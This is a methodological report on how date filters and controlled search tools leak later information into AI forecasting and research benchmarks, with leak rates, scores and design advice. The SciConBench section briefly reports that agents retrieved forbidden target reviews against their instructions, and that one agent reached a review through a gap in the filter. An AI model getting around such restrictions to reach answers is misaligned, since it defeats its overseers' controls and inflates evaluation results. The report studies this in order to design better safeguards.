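Once designers have chosen a cutoff date, they need a search tool that enforces it. The simplest option is an ordinary search engine's date filter. On Google, adding "before:2023-12-09" to a query should limit the results to pages from before that day.

The filter depends on the date the engine has for each page. Google's help page describes the results as documents "last updated before a particular date", but Google often has to estimate when a page was last updated. In its guidance for website owners, Google says it combines several clues, including a date displayed prominently on the page and dates the publisher has put in the page's code, because any one of them can be wrong. The guidance covers the dates displayed next to search results, but the filter presumably uses the same or similar estimates.

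Google launched the filter as a test version in April 2019, and it was still one six years later. Search Engine Roundtable (2019), a news site about search engines, reported that Danny Sullivan, Google's spokesman for search, wrote at launch that the filter would be most useful for news, where Google has the most confidence in its dates. Sullivan explains in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* that websites have no standard way to indicate a publication date and that some pages have no date.

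Even an accurate date applies to the whole page, not to each statement on it. If the engine keeps a page's original date, the filter lets later additions through, as with the edited forum post described earlier. If it uses the date of the last edit, the filter removes any page edited after the cutoff, including text that was public before then.

### An early test

Date filters were unreliable long before anyone used them to test AI. Lewandowski (2004), in *Datumsbeschränkung bei WWW-Suchanfragen*, tested the date filters of the search engines Google, Yahoo and Teoma. He ran 50 user queries from a German search engine with no date filter and again limited to the last six months. His testers then looked for a date on each of the first 20 results. Only about 30% of the pages had a usable date, and the table covers only those pages.

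| Engine | From the last six months, no filter | From the last six months, with filter | Wrongly included by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 48.7% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Yahoo | 40.5% | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Teoma | 37.1% | 37.3% | 62.7% |

A working date filter would have scored 100% in the middle column. Google scored 59.5%, and only when Lewandowski used a special search command, because the date option on its advanced search form had no effect.

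These figures are a poor guide to today's engines because they are 22 years old and come from filters meant to remove old pages, whereas a cutoff has to remove new ones. But the causes Lewandowski identified remain. A web server's date for a file changes even when somebody alters only the layout. The date on which an engine first found a page may be long after its publication. Dates in a page's metadata were very rare (he found them on 4 of about 500 pages), and software may automatically replace a date in the text with the current one. *The Freshness of Web search engines' databases* (Lewandowski, Wahlig and Meyer-Bautor, 2005) reports that he recommended combining all four clues. Google now describes a similar approach.

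### How often later information gets through

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on a forecasting task. In this task, a model has to predict events whose outcomes are already known, using only information from before a cutoff date.

The researchers took 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and used the day each question opened as its cutoff. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran these with the date filter on and collected about 100 pages per question. This gave them 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

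Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, acted as the judge. It read each page together with the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer, then scored the leakage from 0 to 4. Its instructions included examples for an imaginary question about whether countries X and Y would ratify a treaty by 2024, with a cutoff in January 2021.

| Score | Later information on the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
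| 0 | None, or nothing relevant | A "Copyright 2024" notice |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | A strong hint, or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry shows that X ratified in 2023 and that Y isn't eligible |

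Both filters let through a great deal of later information:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or more (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 (direct answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

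The first row includes harmless details such as copyright notices. The other rows depend on the worst of about 100 pages, and an agent that opens only a few pages might never see that one. Among 93 questions that each had at least one Google page with the answer, the average was 2.6 such pages per question. If 3 pages in 100 give the answer and an agent opens 10 at random, it has a 27% chance of opening at least one of them. Real agents pick the results that look most relevant, so their chance could be much higher.

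Two people also scored 134 of the pages to check the judge. Its scores matched theirs on 76.1% of these pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same because neither helps a forecaster. Most disagreements were small. Of the 23 pages that the judge scored 4, the humans gave 18 a 4 and the other five a 3. The judge did not give a 4 to 3 of the 21 pages that the humans scored 4. Agreement may be lower on new pages, because the researchers refined the judge's instructions by checking them against the same human scores.

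The percentages for questions are also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than those for pages, because one wrong score among 100 pages can make a question count as leaking. But the researchers cut very long pages down to their most relevant passages, which may have hidden some leaks. The exact figures are uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large for either filter to be safe to use alone.

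### Four ways past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information reached the search results.

A page that first appeared before the cutoff may include later updates. One question, with a cutoff of 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The results included a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had updated it to include launches through 2023.

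The later information can also appear around the main text, such as in a sidebar or a list of related articles. For the same question, the filter let through a 2016 article whose own text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but its related-articles section included a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer.

A page can reveal an answer by leaving something out. One question, with a cutoff in October 2021, was whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024. The results included a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that didn't mention a war, so a model could reasonably conclude that there hadn't been one. The researchers never scored this kind of leak higher than 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement. This page's address contained "2025/06", so even a simple address check would have caught it.

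The fourth cause is a wrong date on the page. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, the results included a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A second filter that read the date on the page would also have let it through.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give a similar example. They searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

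### Older cutoffs leak more

The share of pages with later information was highest for the oldest cutoffs. None of the questions opened in 2024.

| Year of cutoff | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

Searches with older cutoffs probably leak more because people have had more time to change the pages. Each year also has different questions, so the topics may explain part of the difference. More than half of the Google pages came from 2025 questions, which pulls the overall figure of 33.2% down towards the rate for recent cutoffs. A benchmark built entirely from 2021 papers could have a higher leak rate than this average, and the rate would probably increase every year the benchmark stayed in use.

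### The effect on forecasts

To find out whether the leaks improved forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

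The forecasting model in the test was again gpt-oss-120b. It used different sets of Google pages to answer 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
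| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model's mean score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. With strongly leaking pages, it improved to 0.108. The median score with clean pages was 0.102, so half of those forecasts were within about 32 percentage points of the outcome. With strongly leaking pages, the median was 0.014, so half were within about 12 points. The model was therefore usually on the right side of 50% even with clean pages, but some confident mistakes worsened its mean score.

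The model did no better with clean pages than with no pages. The apparent benefit of search in such a test could therefore come entirely from leaks. Alternatively, the model may have coped badly with more than 70 pages, or removing every page with relevant later information may have also removed the best sources, because people tend to keep good reference pages up to date.

The gap between 0.242 and 0.108 is probably larger than the effect on a whole benchmark. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page with the answer, but 59% of all the questions had no such page on Google. If the score improved by 0.134 on the other 41% and stayed the same on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.055. Questions with strong hints but no direct answer would probably benefit a little too.

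The model also received the leaking pages without the clean ones. In a real search the two would be mixed, so the model might overlook a leak or give it less weight. The experiment had no condition with the full mix of pages, so it didn't measure this effect.

The study used gpt-oss-120b as both judge and forecaster. If the model misread a page as giving the answer, it might score the page 4 and then make the same mistake in its forecast. The human check makes this less of a worry for direct answers, but El Lahib and colleagues recommend using different models for the two roles in future.

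Discarding the leaking pages can also distort the result. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before somebody updated it. The earlier version could have misled a forecaster working at the time. If a filter removes the updated article, the model never sees the misleading version, and its score may be too high even though nothing leaked.

### Leaks through ranking

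Even if every page predated the cutoff and had not changed since, the order of the results could still reveal later information. A search limited to 2022 uses today's ranking system, which may reflect what people have linked to, read and searched for since then. Paleka and colleagues argue that articles that became important after the cutoff may therefore rank higher than they would have at the time.

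In one of their examples, a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president. The date became strongly associated with US politics only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In another, a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

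These examples suggest, but don't prove, that later events changed the ranking. The researchers would need the results Google gave in 2018 to know whether the institute already ranked high. They describe this kind of evidence as a strong hypothesis and don't estimate how much changes in ranking affect forecasts. The percentages from El Lahib and colleagues don't include this effect either, because their judge scored each page's content, not its rank.

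Like today's citation counts, a search ranking based on today's links could reveal which old papers turned out to matter. If two preprints from 2022 propose different explanations and the target paper confirms one of them, that preprint may now rank higher and so point the agent towards the right explanation.

A filter that checks each page can't fix this. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple ranking method that compares only the words in the query with those on the page and gives more weight to rare words. They also suggest using search models from before the cutoff. Both would probably find fewer of the papers a researcher needs.

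### How far this applies to research literature

The leak rates for forecasting questions don't apply directly to research tasks. When a country joins NATO, thousands of pages may mention it, including old pages that people keep up to date. A finding about magnesium and depression may appear only in the target paper, a press release and a few later papers. Direct leaks could be less common because fewer pages contain the answer, but those pages are easier to find because the agent's queries will use the same specific terms.

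A fixed version of a paper, such as the first version of a preprint, doesn't change after its release. If the search tool has the right date for that version and returns only its text, the text can't contain later information. The ranking of search results can still leak information, though, and a paper may be harder to date correctly than a news article. A search engine might date a PDF on a university website to the day somebody uploaded it, or find no date at all.

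Search engines also often link to a web page about a paper instead of a fixed version of it. A preprint's main page normally shows the latest abstract. A journal's page may list later articles that cite the paper, and their titles can reveal results.

Much of the other material researchers use changes constantly. In the magnesium task, somebody might add the new finding to an old encyclopedia article on magnesium. The research team might add the target paper to a years-old project page or put its analysis scripts in an existing code repository. Forum threads also gain new comments. All of these pages could keep their old dates.

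El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or stored copies of web pages, although they didn't test either. Test designers who keep a general search engine could restrict it to fixed versions of papers, which would block most of the pages that change. But the agent would also lose access to the codebooks, software documentation and data pages that are the main reason for giving it a general search engine.

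## Search tools that check every result against the cutoff

A general search engine's date filter leaks partly because nobody checks its results before the agent sees them. Designers can add this check by putting their own search tool between the agent and the live source. The tool forwards each query, inspects the results, and gives the agent only the documents that the task allows.

### What the tool does with each request

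Before a run starts, the designers give the tool the cutoff date and every title and identifier they know for the target paper. The tool then handles each request in five steps:

1. It passes the cutoff to the source, if the source accepts a date limit. The source can then fill its list of results with earlier documents. If the tool only removed later documents afterwards, a search might find ten results and leave the agent with two.
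2. It checks the date of every result again, as Li and colleagues do in BioStudyBench, because the source may have ignored the limit.
3. It removes the target paper, whatever date the source gives for it. It also removes forward links, which lead from an old document to a later one. Lists of citing papers and "related articles" boxes are common examples.
4. It applies the same rules when the agent opens or downloads a document. The agent's own code also needs to go through the tool, or have no internet access at all.
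5. It logs the request, the documents it returned, and the documents it removed, with the reason for each removal.

In the hypothetical version of the magnesium task with a cutoff of 15 August 2026, a search might find these four documents:

| Document | Date given by the source | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Study of zinc and depression in the same survey | 4 March 2021 | Returns it without the list of citing papers |
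| Copy of the target paper on a university website | 2 February 2026 | Removes it because the title matches |
| Commentary on the target paper | 20 August 2026 | Removes it because of the date |
| Codebook for the magnesium measurements | None | Returns it only if the designers have approved it |

The university's website gives the wrong date, perhaps because it shows when the project began, so a date check alone would have let this copy through. The codebook is undated, and a strict rule about missing dates would remove it even though the agent needs it. Designers can avoid this by approving a short list of undated reference pages before the run.

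The tool should also remove documents without telling the agent why. A message such as "target paper removed" would confirm to the agent that it had guessed the right title. The tool should record its reasons in the log instead, so that designers can later check for leaks and for useful documents removed by mistake.

### AstaBench's search tools

*AstaBench*, a set of 11 benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI, applies this approach to a scholarly database. Its designers wanted every agent to search the same papers, since otherwise an agent might score highest because it had a better source rather than better research skills.

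The agents get eight tools. Three search for papers by topic, title or passages in the text. Two fetch the record of one paper or of several at once. Another two find an author and list that author's papers, and the last lists the papers that cite a given paper. Each tool can lead to a paper published after the cutoff, so the cutoff has to cover all eight. If the search tools had a cutoff but the author tools didn't, an agent could find a researcher through an old paper and then list everything they had published since.

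The tools can limit their output to papers dated before a cutoff, excluding the cutoff day itself, and *AstaBench* sets this date separately for each benchmark. PaperFindingBench, which tests how well agents find papers that match a description, uses the 1 June 2025 cutoff mentioned earlier. Another benchmark, which asks for long answers to computer science questions, uses 1 May 2025, and two sets of biology questions use 17 October 2024. In a benchmark where agents build tables comparing papers, the passage search covers only a fixed list of papers for each problem.

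PaperFindingBench has no hidden target paper. Its cutoff, the date when the designers created the benchmark, is instead meant to keep the correct answers the same. If the database kept growing, an agent tested a year later might find good papers that weren't on the original answer list.

The tools also affect what an agent finds in ways unrelated to dates. Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, describes a program that writes and improves agents for this benchmark. According to the documentation he gave the program, topic searches worded as questions or requests, such as "Could you suggest research that investigates X?", return nothing, while searching for just "X" returns a full list. An agent that words its searches as it would for Google could therefore miss papers that the cutoff allows.

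Borthwick also checks the agents' evidence against the record of what the tools returned. For queries about a topic, an agent has to support each paper it submits with passages quoted from that paper. His software discards any passage that doesn't match text the agent retrieved during the same run. This stops agents from inventing quotations or relying on passages they remember from training.

### The unfiltered lists of citing papers

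The same documentation describes a gap in PaperFindingBench's date filter. According to Borthwick, the filter doesn't cover the lists of citing papers. An agent can look up a paper from 2020, ask which papers cite it, and get some published after June 2025.

In this benchmark, such a leak can lower an agent's score. One practice query asks for papers from after 2022 that cite the language model DistilBERT and have more than 50 citations. The answer list contains 172 papers. An agent that relies on the unfiltered list may add papers from after the cutoff, and the scorer will count them as wrong. If the tools show current citation counts, the agent may also add papers from before the cutoff that have passed 50 citations since the designers made the answer list.

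Of the 267 test queries, 73 work like this, with a fixed answer list. The other 194 describe a topic, and a language model uses the passages the agent quotes to judge whether each submitted paper is relevant. The documentation says the scorer treats papers from after the cutoff as wrong, but a relevant one could earn credit on these queries unless the scorer also checks its date.

Strong agents are likely to use these lists. The highest-scoring agent that Borthwick reports starts from papers that match all its criteria, then follows citations to the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. The same gap would be much more serious in a task with a target paper. The target paper usually cites the main earlier work on its question, so an agent could find it by reading the list of papers that cite one of those earlier papers.

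It isn't clear whether anyone has fixed the gap. Borthwick reprints the warning and doesn't mention any change to the tool, but the documentation comes from one of his earlier runs, so it may be out of date. Anyone using the benchmark can check by requesting the papers that cite a well-known older paper and looking for dates after 1 June 2025.

### SciConBench and its filter

The SciConBench benchmark, which Jung and colleagues built from Cochrane reviews, uses a controlled tool on the open web, where dates are less reliable than in a scholarly database.

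The benchmark had 9,107 reviews on 1 January 2026 and grows every month. The latest knowledge cutoff among the models Jung and colleagues tested was the end of January 2025. For the main test, they used the 268 reviews that came out after that date, so none of the models could have seen them in training.

A language model turned each review's stated objective into a question, and the agent had to answer it in one paragraph. One review, from 31 October 2025, assesses a form of talking therapy for insomnia in people with cancer. The reviewers found 21 trials and concluded that the therapy may bring small improvements, mostly with low or very low certainty. To match that conclusion, an agent has to find the evidence, judge how good it is and avoid overstating the result.

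The agent has three tools: Google search, a search for passages in research papers, and a page reader. The filter runs on the server behind these tools, so the agent sees only what remains. Its rules depend on the tool:

| Rule | Google search | Paper search | Page reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove results from Cochrane's web addresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remove results whose titles contain "cochrane" or match a Cochrane review | Yes | Yes | No |
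| Remove anything published after the target review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remove pages whose text contains "cochrane" or the target review's title | No | No | Yes |

The page reader has no date rule. If an agent follows a link to a later news article that reports the review's findings without naming Cochrane or the review, the filter does not block the article.

Jung and colleagues also noticed that one agent had used the page reader to reach a target review by a route the text rule didn't cover. They closed that route and expect to keep updating the rules as agents find others.

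The filter had to be adapted for commercial agents that run on a company's own servers. OpenAI's agents could use the same tools over the internet. Before each question, the test software sent the target review's title and date to the tools, then read the settings back to check them. Without this step, the tools might have filtered results using the previous review's title and date.

Perplexity's agents accept only the company's own search, so Jung and colleagues used its date limit and a list of up to 20 blocked addresses per question. For one agent, they repeated the question and blocked each new leak until no more appeared or the list was full. This cost too much for the other agent, so they blocked pages that the filter had often removed when other models answered the same question. They call this a "best-effort" version, and its results may not be fully comparable with the rest.

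The hand check of 150 outputs, described earlier, covered 50 from each tool. The page reader made the most mistakes:

| Tool | Harmless outputs removed (of 25 removed) | Leaks missed (of 25 let through) |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | 2 | 0 |
| Paper search | 0 | 1 |
| Page reader | 3 | 1 |

### Factual F1

To score an answer, Jung and colleagues use language models to split it into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. They do the same with the conclusions in the Cochrane review. Another model then compares the two texts and produces three numbers:

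Factual precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

Factual recall = share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions that the agent's answer supports

Factual F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts. The review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other three, so precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the answer also covers four of the eight facts in the reviewers' conclusions, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.52. The published scores are F1 averaged across questions.

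Copying the reviewers' conclusions word for word scores 0.95, so the scoring method lowers scores very little. But a high score shows agreement with the review, which isn't always the same as being right. The reviewers of the insomnia treatment searched for trials in April 2025, six months before their review came out. An agent may read trials from those six months and report a correct result that the review doesn't mention, which would lower its precision.

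The judging model agreed with individual doctors on 69.5% of the precision labels and 85.4% of the recall labels, about as often as the two doctors agreed with each other (69.1% and 83.2%). These labels are therefore fairly uncertain even for experts, but the same judge scored every setting, so its errors matter less when comparing settings.

### Scores without tools, with open tools and with filtered tools

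Three models answered the questions with no tools, with unfiltered tools and with filtered tools. The other five systems always use search, so they have no score without it.

| System | No tools | Open tools | Filtered tools | Change from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 | −0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 | −0.085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 | −0.020 |
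| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 | −0.172 |
| Sonar Deep Research | – | 0.351 | 0.237 | −0.115 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 | −0.030 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 | −0.113 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 | −0.170 |

(Sonar Deep Research answered only 100 of the questions because of its cost. Some changes differ by 0.001 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

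Filtering lowered all eight scores, by 0.020 to 0.172. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1 with and without filtering, but its score fell by a third with filtering. The smallest changes are less certain. Jung and colleagues calculated that, with 268 questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.037 between two models, and the chance is lower for smaller differences. Gemini's fall of 0.020 could be mostly random variation, although all eight scores would be unlikely to fall if the filter had no effect.

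Jung and colleagues later tested newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 0.411 with filtered tools. That is 0.074 above o3-deep-research but less than half of what copying the reviewers' conclusions would score. If GPT-6.1 Sol answered the same 268 questions, part of its lead could come from training, because all those reviews came out before 2026 and a newer model may have seen them. Filtering also reduced the benefit of search for four newer open-weight models.

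### How much of the fall is leakage

Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance with open tools came from finding the published answer. The logs support this to some extent, since agents did retrieve target reviews against their instructions. But a filter that also removes legitimate evidence can lower the score for another reason:

Fall in score = benefit of the leaks removed + benefit of the legitimate evidence removed

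The experiment measures only the total.

The rule about the word "cochrane" could remove a lot of legitimate evidence. It blocks earlier Cochrane reviews on related questions, which a human researcher would probably read first. It can also block work by people with no connection to Cochrane. The insomnia reviewers, for example, searched the Cochrane Central Register of Controlled Trials and used Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. Many other research teams use both and name them in their methods sections, so the page reader would block the full text of their papers, including independent reviews of the same treatment.

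In the hand check, 5 of the 75 removed outputs (about 7%) were harmless, which suggests that such mistakes are fairly rare. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 15%. The measured rate also depends on what the researchers counted as harmless. If they treated every Cochrane page as a leak, they would have counted the removal of a useful older review as correct.

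Even a low error rate can add up because the filter removes so much. Its removal rate for Google search ranged from 49.6% to 81.8%, depending on the agent. If these are shares of individual results, a list of ten loses between five and eight. At the error rate found for Google search (2 in 25), an agent that runs ten searches would lose about five harmless results on average, though it might find the same information elsewhere. It would also have far fewer results to choose from, unless the tool fetched replacements.

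Leakage isn't the only thing affecting the results. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with filtered search than without tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only 0.006 better. Removing leaks can't explain a score below the one without tools, because the model had no access to the review in that setting either. Either these models used search badly, or the filter had removed much of what made search useful.

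For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the first explanation fits better. With filtered search, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 0.382 without tools to 0.408, but its precision fell from 0.366 to 0.294. Claude's scores changed in the same way. Both models apparently still found relevant evidence and covered more of the reviewers' conclusions, but they added more statements that the review contradicted or didn't support. Some of those statements may have been true. Gemini's precision and recall both fell, so lost evidence may still explain its result.

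A close reading of 20 agent logs suggests the same thing. Jung and colleagues found problems with how the agent combined its evidence, such as overstating a very uncertain result, in 18 logs, and problems with finding or choosing sources in only 6. This is weak evidence about the filter, however, because someone reading a log may not notice that the agent never saw a useful paper.

The results for Perplexity's agents support the leakage explanation more strongly. Their filter used only the date limit and at most 20 blocked addresses, with no rule about words in the page text. Yet Sonar Reasoning Pro had the largest fall, 0.172. Twenty pages are a tiny part of the medical literature, so losing them should matter this much only if they were unusually helpful, as a copy of the answer would be. Alternatively, the date limit may have caused the fall by removing undated pages or older papers with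 wrong dates.

The agents' instructions also limit how much the missing Cochrane reviews can explain. For every system except DR Tulu, the instructions ruled out Cochrane reviews in both the open and the filtered setting. An agent that followed the instructions would have lost nothing when the filter removed an older Cochrane review, but it could still have lost other papers that contained the word "Cochrane".

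Some leaks remained in the filtered setting. News coverage can pass the filter, and so can an earlier version of a review if it has a different title. These leaks make the fall smaller than it would be with a perfect filter, while lost evidence makes it larger. Leakage probably explains most of the larger falls, such as o3-deep-research's, but that agent's fall of 0.17 does not measure how much leakage helped it.

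Two more runs would help separate the causes. In the first, the filter would remove only the target review, its earlier versions and anything published later, and the instructions would allow other Cochrane reviews. If scores rose well above those with the current filter, and a check of the logs found no new leaks, then lost evidence must explain part of the fall. In the second, the tools would leave the target review available but remove as many harmless results as the current filter removes in total. The agent could still find the answer, so any fall in scores would come from having less to read.

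## Frozen collections of papers and web pages

Designers can search all of a frozen snapshot for leaks before any agent uses it, because the snapshot doesn't change. By contrast, a tool that checks every result still searches a source that changes from day to day.

### Building and serving a snapshot

*FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast news events day by day, uses articles from CCNews, a large news archive. Removing duplicates left 7.36 million articles from 141 sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. In a collection of papers, the usual duplicates are the preprint and journal version of the same study. If the builder merges the two records carelessly, the journal version's text can end up with the preprint's earlier date.

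Each document needs a date, and a paper revised since its release also needs the right version, as described earlier. In *FutureSim*, the agent can read only articles dated up to the current simulated day. About 7.12 million are available at the start, and another 244,000 are added over the 88 days.

The next step is to build an index, which lets a search tool find matching documents without reading the whole collection. A keyword index ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, with more weight given to rare words, usually using a formula called BM25. An embedding index converts each document and the query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. *FutureSim* combines the two methods, and each search returns five passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

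Designers also need a way to show that two teams have the same collection. Chaganti (2026) stored the collection of papers for *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files. Changing one character in one paper produces a different code, so teams can compare codes to check that their collections match.

Finally, the agent must have no other source. *FutureSim* switches off web search and the commands that download pages, and it blocks the agent from opening the folders that hold later articles. It uses a local collection because of faults found in the date filters of commercial search services.

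### Saving pages before anyone knows the answer

Designers who build a collection after the target paper appears still have to work out which of today's pages existed at the cutoff and what they contained then. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem. The benchmark, from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, gives agents past forecasting questions, each with tens of thousands of stored web pages.

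FutureSearch saves web pages before the forecasting question resolves, according to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A page saved before an event can't contain the outcome, even if the date on the page is wrong. The page may still be too recent, because a forecast set in May shouldn't use a page from June. The server therefore also applies a cutoff date to each question and returns nothing later.

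*ForecastGym* (2026) shows how much it matters to save pages before a question resolves. For 60 resolved questions, it compares search results saved while the questions were open with results from date-filtered searches run after they resolved. Tavily, Exa and Serper are search services that software can query. A lower Brier score means a better forecast.

| Source of the search results | Share flagged as leaking | Brier score |
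|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved at the time | 3% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 18% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 27% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 17% | 0.194 |

Most of the 3% were false alarms or facts that were already public when the forecast was due. Results from the later searches made the forecaster look much better than it was. The improvement was statistically significant for Tavily and Exa but not for Serper.

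The saved pages still improved forecasts in some studies. In *ForecastGym*, evidence from Tavily improved the scores of all five models tested, by 0.035 to 0.082. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that search helped all eight of their models. El Lahib and colleagues, however, found that their model forecast no better with clean pages than with none.

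A search of stored pages isn't fully repeatable if a live search engine ranks them, because the same query could return a different order a month later. A live ranking could also leak later information. Ranking the pages with a local index avoids both problems. FutureSearch serves its stored pages through a search engine called RetroSearch but doesn't explain how RetroSearch ranks them.

Research papers are harder to save in time. Forecasting questions have a known end date, so the company knows when to collect, but outsiders rarely know that a research team is about to publish a particular result. Designers would have to copy a scholarly database at regular intervals and then wait for suitable target papers to appear, much as Gracia plans to keep a copy of PubMed for each future ranking.

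### Papers selected by field and year

Most collections of papers are therefore assembled afterwards. Designers can still keep them largely independent of the answers if they choose papers by field and year. *ScholarCatalyst* does this on a fairly large scale. It tests whether search systems can find "catalyst papers", earlier work whose ideas moved a project forward or could have done so.

The developers asked 184 researchers to review 207 of their own past computer science projects. The researchers checked 894 questions describing what they had wanted to find out when the projects began, then marked which of the suggested papers were catalysts. The developers reworded 130 of these questions because a phrase gave away the eventual solution or treated the work as finished. Filtering the documents would not have caught these leaks, because they were in the questions themselves.

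The collection contains 190,896 papers. About 181,000 are arXiv papers from 2020 to 2024 in the main areas of computer science. The remaining 5% or so come from the reference lists of the 207 projects' papers, so the collection isn't completely independent of the answers. The developers filtered the collection by date for each question and blocked access to the web.

The best embedding index placed 48% of the catalyst papers in its top 20 results. It did better on narrow questions about one subfield (51%) than on a project's central question (39%). Agents found only 42%, although they could search the same index without limit. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 found 51%, but that model may have seen the finished papers in training.

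The developers' explanation is that catalyst papers were no more similar to the question than related papers the researchers had rejected. An agent that rewords its query still gets the papers most similar to the new wording. Real research is probably even harder, because arXiv alone has more than three million papers, about sixteen times as many as this collection.

### Collections built around the answers

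A collection chosen by field and year may lack a document the agent needs. Designers can rule this out by starting from the answers and including the documents that support them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark described earlier.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking whether a person could answer each question from those pages. Of the original 1,266 questions, 830 remained. The others were removed because o3 offered no usable evidence (124), because the researchers couldn't download a page (137), or because the question failed the human check (175). The remaining questions may be slightly easier than average, because all the evidence for them could be found and saved.

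A collection of only supporting pages would make the search trivial. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and saved the results as misleading near-matches. For a question about a scientist who fits five clues, the near-matches might include pages about scientists who fit two. The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 76 near-matches and 6.1 supporting documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

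Because the documents never change, the researchers could swap the search index and leave everything else alone:

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with an embedding index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

These models are all more than a year old, but the index has a large effect on their scores. Two teams could test Claude Opus 4 on identical documents, and one could report 16% while the other reports 36%. To make scores comparable, teams need the same index and the same number of results per search, as well as a matching fingerprint of the documents.

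Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents directly, and its accuracy rose to 93.5%. Most of its failures in the main test therefore came from not finding the evidence. This would be harder to show on the live web, where a model might also answer wrongly because a page had disappeared.

To check whether the small collection had distorted the results, the researchers added documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. This brought the total to 9.77 million documents, almost 100 times the original size (the paper says "roughly 10 times").

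| Agent | Index | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Embedding | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 | Embedding | 10.4% | 8.3% |

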